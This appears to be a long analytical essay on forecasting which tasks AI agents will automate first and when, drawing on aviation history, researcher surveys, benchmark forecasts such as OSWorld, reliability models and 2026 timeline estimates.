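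According to Su, web work is hard for agents because a screen shows only part of a hidden program, and the agent has to work out that program's rules. Every site has its own rules and terms. An issue in GitHub is a ticket in Jira and a card in Trello, and some shops make customers log in before paying while others let them create an account afterwards. Agents also don't know people's habits and preferences, such as which brand of groceries to buy, or a workplace's unwritten rules, such as who has to approve a purchase.

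Like Moravec, Su describes a surprising pattern in what is hard for machines, but Su attributes it to hidden information and unwritten knowledge. This explanation does not depend on evolution, which did not select people for using checkout pages well.

Results from late 2026 support only part of Su's argument. The best agents now have little trouble with buttons and menus on short office jobs. Su warned that agents might fall short of true autonomy "for years to come", but on short, clearly specified jobs they reached it in little more than a year. On longer jobs, agents still overlook a colleague's approval or follow an instruction that a later message has replaced, much as one would expect from Su's points about context and undocumented know-how.

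Moravec's paradox has largely disappeared from office and web work. Most short tasks that people find easy are now easy for agents too, with exceptions such as the drifting advertisement, and agents usually fail at jobs that take people hours.

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist then at the University of Washington, answered Brooks in *Intelligence without Robots* (Etzioni, 1993) by proposing software robots. He expected agents to be easier to build in software, where experiments would be cheap and there would be no problems with cameras and motors. His group built a software robot for the Unix operating system, where it could type commands and did not have to read a screen. It still had to plan with incomplete information and act before its plan was finished, and these became two of the group's main research problems.

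## What the ordering of tasks can tell a forecaster

Etzioni expected software agents to be easier to build than physical robots, which is a prediction about order but not dates. A forecaster usually also wants to know when machines will first manage a task, how long they will then take to become dependable, and whether success at one task carries over to others. People often mistake one of these predictions for another. Cathcart, for example, took a demonstration of level flight by Sperry's stabiliser to show that it could dependably do every part of a pilot's job.

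### Seven tasks, scored with hindsight

The history of flight suggests that a task should be easier to automate if its surroundings are simple or have been prepared, instruments or screens show the facts that matter, feedback arrives often, the machine has plenty of time for each decision, and people can tell clearly whether the result is good. The table scores seven tasks from 0 (poor) to 2 (good) on each of these five features and gives a rough date for the first convincing success.

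| Task | Prepared | Observable | Frequent feedback | Tolerates delay | Clear success | Total | First convincing success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise flight | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 9 | About 1929 |
| Automatic landing | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 1937 |
| Simulated dogfight | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 8 | Mid-1970s or 2020 |
| City driving | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | About 2020 |
| Spreadsheet edit, requested in words | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 2025 |
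| Expense claim across several applications | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | Only partly, 2026 |
| Month-long project | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Not yet |

Seven tasks make 21 pairs, and we know which task was automated first in 20 of them. The exception is the claim and the project, since agents can't yet do either dependably. The totals put 15 of the 20 pairs in the right order and one in the wrong order, and leave four tied.

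Tolerance for delay, used alone, puts 12 of the 20 pairs in the wrong order, because office work allows plenty of time and flying allows little. Speed was never an obstacle for an autopilot, but it is for a language model, so this feature helps to predict which kind of machine will suit a task but not which task will be automated first. Without that column, the totals put 16 pairs in the right order, tie three and get one wrong.

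The table's remaining mistake is that it puts the spreadsheet edit before city driving, which was automated first. Spreadsheet macros had been replaying fixed edits for decades, but before language models no machine could reliably turn a written request into the right steps, and none of the five features measures that. A sixth column for "the machine doesn't have to interpret a request" could correct the error, but it would prove nothing, since anyone can add columns until the table fits.

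The scores have the same weakness, because they were assigned after the outcomes were known. A forecaster in 1965 could not have listed the spreadsheet edit, since electronic spreadsheets for ordinary users arrived only around 1979. Most of the pairs are also easy to order. For example, almost any sensible list would put cruise flight ahead of a month-long project. Driving and spreadsheet editing are one of the few pairs whose order people might have argued about in advance, and the table has them in the wrong order.

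The totals don't help predict when a task will be automated. Automatic landing and the spreadsheet edit both score 8, but machines managed the landing in 1937 and the edit in 2025.

### What AI researchers expected

Forecasts written down in advance are a fairer test. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers on when AI would reach various milestones, including 32 specific tasks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, which added new tasks. The table gives the year by which each group as a whole saw an even chance of success.

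| Milestone | Survey | Even chance by about | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 2016 | 2019 | Not publicly met by February 2023 |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2016 | 2020 | Met by February 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2016 | 2022 | Not publicly met by February 2023 |
| Write good Python code for simple algorithms | 2016 | 2024 | Met by February 2023 |
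| Wire a new house | 2023 | 2040 | Open |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 2023 | 2050 | Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 |

The February 2023 judgements come from Levermore (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, who checked all 32 forecasts from the first survey. The researchers' probabilities implied that about nine milestones would have been reached by then, and Levermore judged that ten had, so the forecasts were good on overall pace.

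The researchers were less accurate in predicting which milestones would be met. Levermore used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting a milestone met as 1 and one missed as 0. Lower is better, and a forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. When Levermore shuffled their dates at random among the milestones, the score worsened to 0.31, so the order they predicted seems to have contained some information.

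But giving every milestone the same chance would have scored almost as well. The researchers' expected total was nine out of 32, or 28%. If every milestone had been given a 28% chance, the ten that were met would each contribute 0.72², or about 0.52, and the 22 others 0.28², or about 0.08, for an average of 0.216.

Levermore's table also lets us test how well the researchers predicted the order of the milestones. Pairing each of the ten milestones met with each of the 22 missed gives 220 pairs. The researchers gave the earlier date to the milestone that was met in 105 pairs and to the one that was missed in 57, and the other 58 were ties. That is a little better than guessing. The scoring is slightly harsh on them, because Levermore rounded most probabilities down to 10%, 50% or 90%, and some of the judgements about what AI had achieved are debatable.

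Levermore found that AI had moved faster than expected in writing text and code, and slower in games and robotics. A forecaster using the five features would probably also have expected faster progress in games, which have clear rules, full information and frequent scores. Games may have come late partly because few laboratories had a reason to spend a year on one like Angry Birds. The survey asked when a leading laboratory could do each task within a year if it chose to, but outsiders can see only what laboratories actually did.

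The 2023 survey contained a larger mistake about order. It put wiring a house 17 years away, proving theorems good enough for a top journal 22 years away, and solving a problem of the Riemann hypothesis's stature 27 years away. Claude's proof came three years later, with a mathematician guiding the approach, and before any robot was known to have wired a house. Moravec's ordering and Wei's rule about checking would both have put mathematics before wiring.

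Long-range dates were even less stable. The 2023 survey also asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents asked for the year by which this had a 50% chance of happening gave answers about 17 years away. Those asked for the probability by particular years gave answers that implied a 50% chance only after 34 years. The combined answer was 2047, 13 years earlier than the 2022 answer. When the survey asked about every *occupation* instead of every task, the answer was 2116. Nobody has a good explanation for the gap of almost 70 years between forecasts for two such similar events.

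### One-year forecasts for office agents

Forecasts are more accurate when they cover a single year and the target is a test score. At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to predict scores for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their answers with the results. Most of the 421 participants were fairly new to AI work and expected rapid progress. The median forecast for OSWorld was 60%, when the score stood at 24.5%, and the actual result was 72.6%. The median was almost exactly right for a test of very hard mathematics (40% forecast, 40.7% actual) and too high for a programming test (88% forecast, 80.9% actual).

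Some people made low forecasts for OSWorld because they expected it to need good vision, which language models lacked. Epoch AI thinks they gave this too much weight, because an agent can do much of the test without using the graphical interface. Automatic landing avoided the need to see the runway in much the same way. A feature that makes a task hard for people, or hard by the obvious method, slows a machine down only if there is no other way to do the task.

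*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 about how AI might develop, made a firmer prediction, an OSWorld score of 65% in mid-2025, against 38% for OpenAI's Operator agent. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) points out that this was one of only two concrete numbers in the scenario's mid-2025 chapter. *Checking in on AI-2027* found a score above 65% on 3 October 2025, a month or two late. The agent, from the company Simular, chose among ten attempts at each task and was tested on OSWorld-Verified instead of the original OSWorld. A July update had also altered most of the original's tasks, so none of these comparisons is exact.

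The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, or 75% if every prediction counted equally. The scenario had also predicted that agents would be able to order food or add up a month's expenses, but would be unreliable and struggle to win many users. The project judged this broadly correct. It is probably the most useful part of the forecast, because it distinguished rising test scores from dependable service.

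Benchmark scores are a poor guide to how much people will use AI, and can suggest either too much use or too little. The AI Digest participants expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Participants could also give ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. 87% of these ranges were right for a test of machine-learning research, compared with 58% for revenue. Unreliable agents were evidently worth paying for sooner than even enthusiasts expected, perhaps because programmers could test the results.

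### The wait for dependable service

Automatic landing took more than three decades to get from its first success to airline service in fog, while agents went from failing most of OSWorld's short tasks to finishing most of them in just over two years. One cause of the difference is that automatic landing has to be more reliable, and Ord's simple model of failure can be used to estimate the effect of that requirement.

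An agent succeeds half the time when its time horizon matches the length of the task, and in Ord's model it needs a horizon 1 ÷ log₂(1/p) times as long to succeed with probability p. If horizons double every D months, the wait is

wait = D × log₂(1 ÷ log₂(1/p))

For 99% success, the horizon has to be 69 times the length of the task, which takes 6.1 doublings. The table uses the recent doubling time of 3.6 months and METR's older estimate of seven months.

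| Success rate needed | Wait if horizons double every 3.6 months | Wait if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 months | 11 months |
| 99% | 22 months | 3.6 years |
| 99.9% | 2.8 years | 5.5 years |
| All but one in ten million | 6.8 years | 13 years |

These waits are probably too short. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was much shorter than the model predicts, and at the ratio between its 50% and 80% horizons, getting from 50% to 80% would take a year instead of six months. Failures that recur on the same jobs may not disappear as the average improves. They also make it hard to reach the standard in the last row by duplicating equipment, as aviation did.

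The calculation also leaves out everything outside the machine, such as the ground equipment and official approvals that automatic landing had to wait for. Office agents can do without most of this when a person checks their work. A company that wanted an agent to pay suppliers without human review might wait much longer than the table suggests.

### Two kinds of task at OpenAI

Flight and office work differ in so many ways, and their machines come from such different periods, that it is hard to isolate the effect of any one feature. Comparing many tasks within one company that uses the same generation of models is a cleaner test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) measured how the company's researchers use coding agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), from August to mid-October the agents succeeded without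 human help on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, and on 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

The features predict the correct order. A training run produces a steady stream of numbers, and problems often show up directly in them. Serving code has to fit into a large existing system, and some faults appear only under heavy use. On the five-feature scale, monitoring might score 8 and serving code 6. But someone who gave more credit to programmers' automatic tests could also score serving code 8, and the scale would then predict no order.

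The gap could have two other causes. Most training runs may go smoothly, and if three-quarters of them did, an agent that never raised an alarm would be right 75% of the time. Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents, so they may have given them easy monitoring jobs and hard programming ones.

The kind of task still seems to matter more than its length. In October, the agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. That 11-point gap is much smaller than the 54-point gap between monitoring and serving code, though comparing only two kinds of work may exaggerate the difference.

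In March the figures for the two lengths had been 23% and 13%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that better models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the rise. Changes in delegation could produce a rise about this large on their own. Suppose researchers delegated only monitoring and serving code, and agents' success rates stayed at 79% for monitoring and 25% for serving code. If nearly all the jobs were serving code, the average would be about 25%. If 39% of them were monitoring, it would be 46%. The Rundown AI had reported in September that monitoring and troubleshooting were growing as a share of what agents did. Models did improve a great deal between March and October, so delegation can't explain the whole rise, but a forecaster who extrapolated from 23% and 46% might partly be extrapolating a change in researchers'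 habits.

### Do general-purpose models make the order obsolete?

Ordering tasks by their features made most sense when each task needed its own machine. Engineers who had built a control loop to hold altitude still had to build one for the landing flare, and neither helped to automate reading cheques. A language model trained on a huge range of text improves at programming, mathematics and spreadsheets together. Epoch AI found that scores on OSWorld and on hard mathematics largely rise with scores on programming and AI research, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying ability. If so, the first and tenth office tasks may be automated within months of each other, and knowing their order would be of little help to a forecaster.

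How people use agents gives this some support. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied Codex, which OpenAI designed for software development and released in April 2025. Its active users increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. Among OpenAI's own legal staff, the median employee generated 13 times as much text with its AI tools in June 2026 as in November 2025. The quantity of text is a weak measure of useful work, and OpenAI employed or paid several of the researchers. Even so, Codex spread beyond the work it was designed for, which an autopilot could not have done.

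The opposing case is that general ability lets a model attempt every task, but the task's features still determine whether anyone can rely on the result. OpenAI's agents show a wide spread even though similar models did all the work. The Rundown AI reported that in OpenAI's September figures, people had to step in during more than half of the *successful* tasks lasting four to eight hours. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, but "led" meant doing most of a task under human supervision. Codex adoption is nearly universal inside OpenAI, but Johnston and colleagues found it lower and more uneven elsewhere.

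Carry-over is also weakest where goals are vague. Epoch AI warns that tests of AI research use "clean" tasks with good feedback, unlike real projects with millions of lines of code. In a separate review, it concluded that mastering the OSWorld test would show only that a model could carry out simple, realistic tasks. Agents' much lower scores on the longer tasks of OSWorld's successor supported this conclusion. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* similarly criticises people who conclude from METR's software tasks that AI will soon replace much of the office workforce. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best model scores 12% on a test of expert work in fields such as chip design, law and finance. Kan, Megalaa and Patel designed the test to stretch the best models, which partly explains the low score.

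Each side is right about a different prediction. The features are now much less useful for predicting which task a model will manage first, as the surveyed researchers found with Python and mathematics, but they are still quite useful for predicting how much checking a task will need afterwards. A manager deciding what to delegate would therefore benefit from asking whether the facts are on the screen and whether mistakes show up quickly, even if the same model can attempt every job in the office.

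### Forecasts in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the most careful recent dates for automating office work as a whole. Between 20 April and 11 May, it asked a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) when most of the panel would agree that there was a system that could outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system would have to do so on at least 90% of the useful tasks and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

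The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, but expected it in 2047. Because the 2050 date assumes that it happens before 2100, the experts' forecast implies only about a 40% chance by 2050, half of the 80%. The experts were also unsure of the date, putting a quarter of the probability before 2039 and another quarter after 2065.

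Other forecasters give much earlier dates for narrower milestones. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project's Daniel Kokotajlo expected the full automation of coding in 2029, and his colleague Eli Lifland expected it in the early 2030s. These dates are earlier than 2050 partly because they come from different people and partly because code is easy to check. The institute's definition also includes managers, lawyers and everyone else whose work has no automated tests.

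Such dates move often. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland pushed theirs later during 2025 and brought them forward again in 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved them slightly earlier still. One cause is that the trends change. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) put the growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027. In November horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, which is still about tenfold a year. A horizon has to double 7.4 times to grow from one hour to a working month of about 167 hours, which takes 27 months at the recent rate and 52 at METR's older one. Kinniment and colleagues add that capabilities are getting harder to measure, so even the starting point is becoming less certain.

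The institute's panel also forecast the length of software task that AI could complete 80% of the time. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. The median superforecaster gave an even chance that AI would reach eight hours by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. If the task length kept doubling every 3.6 months after May, it would have passed eight hours in October 2026.
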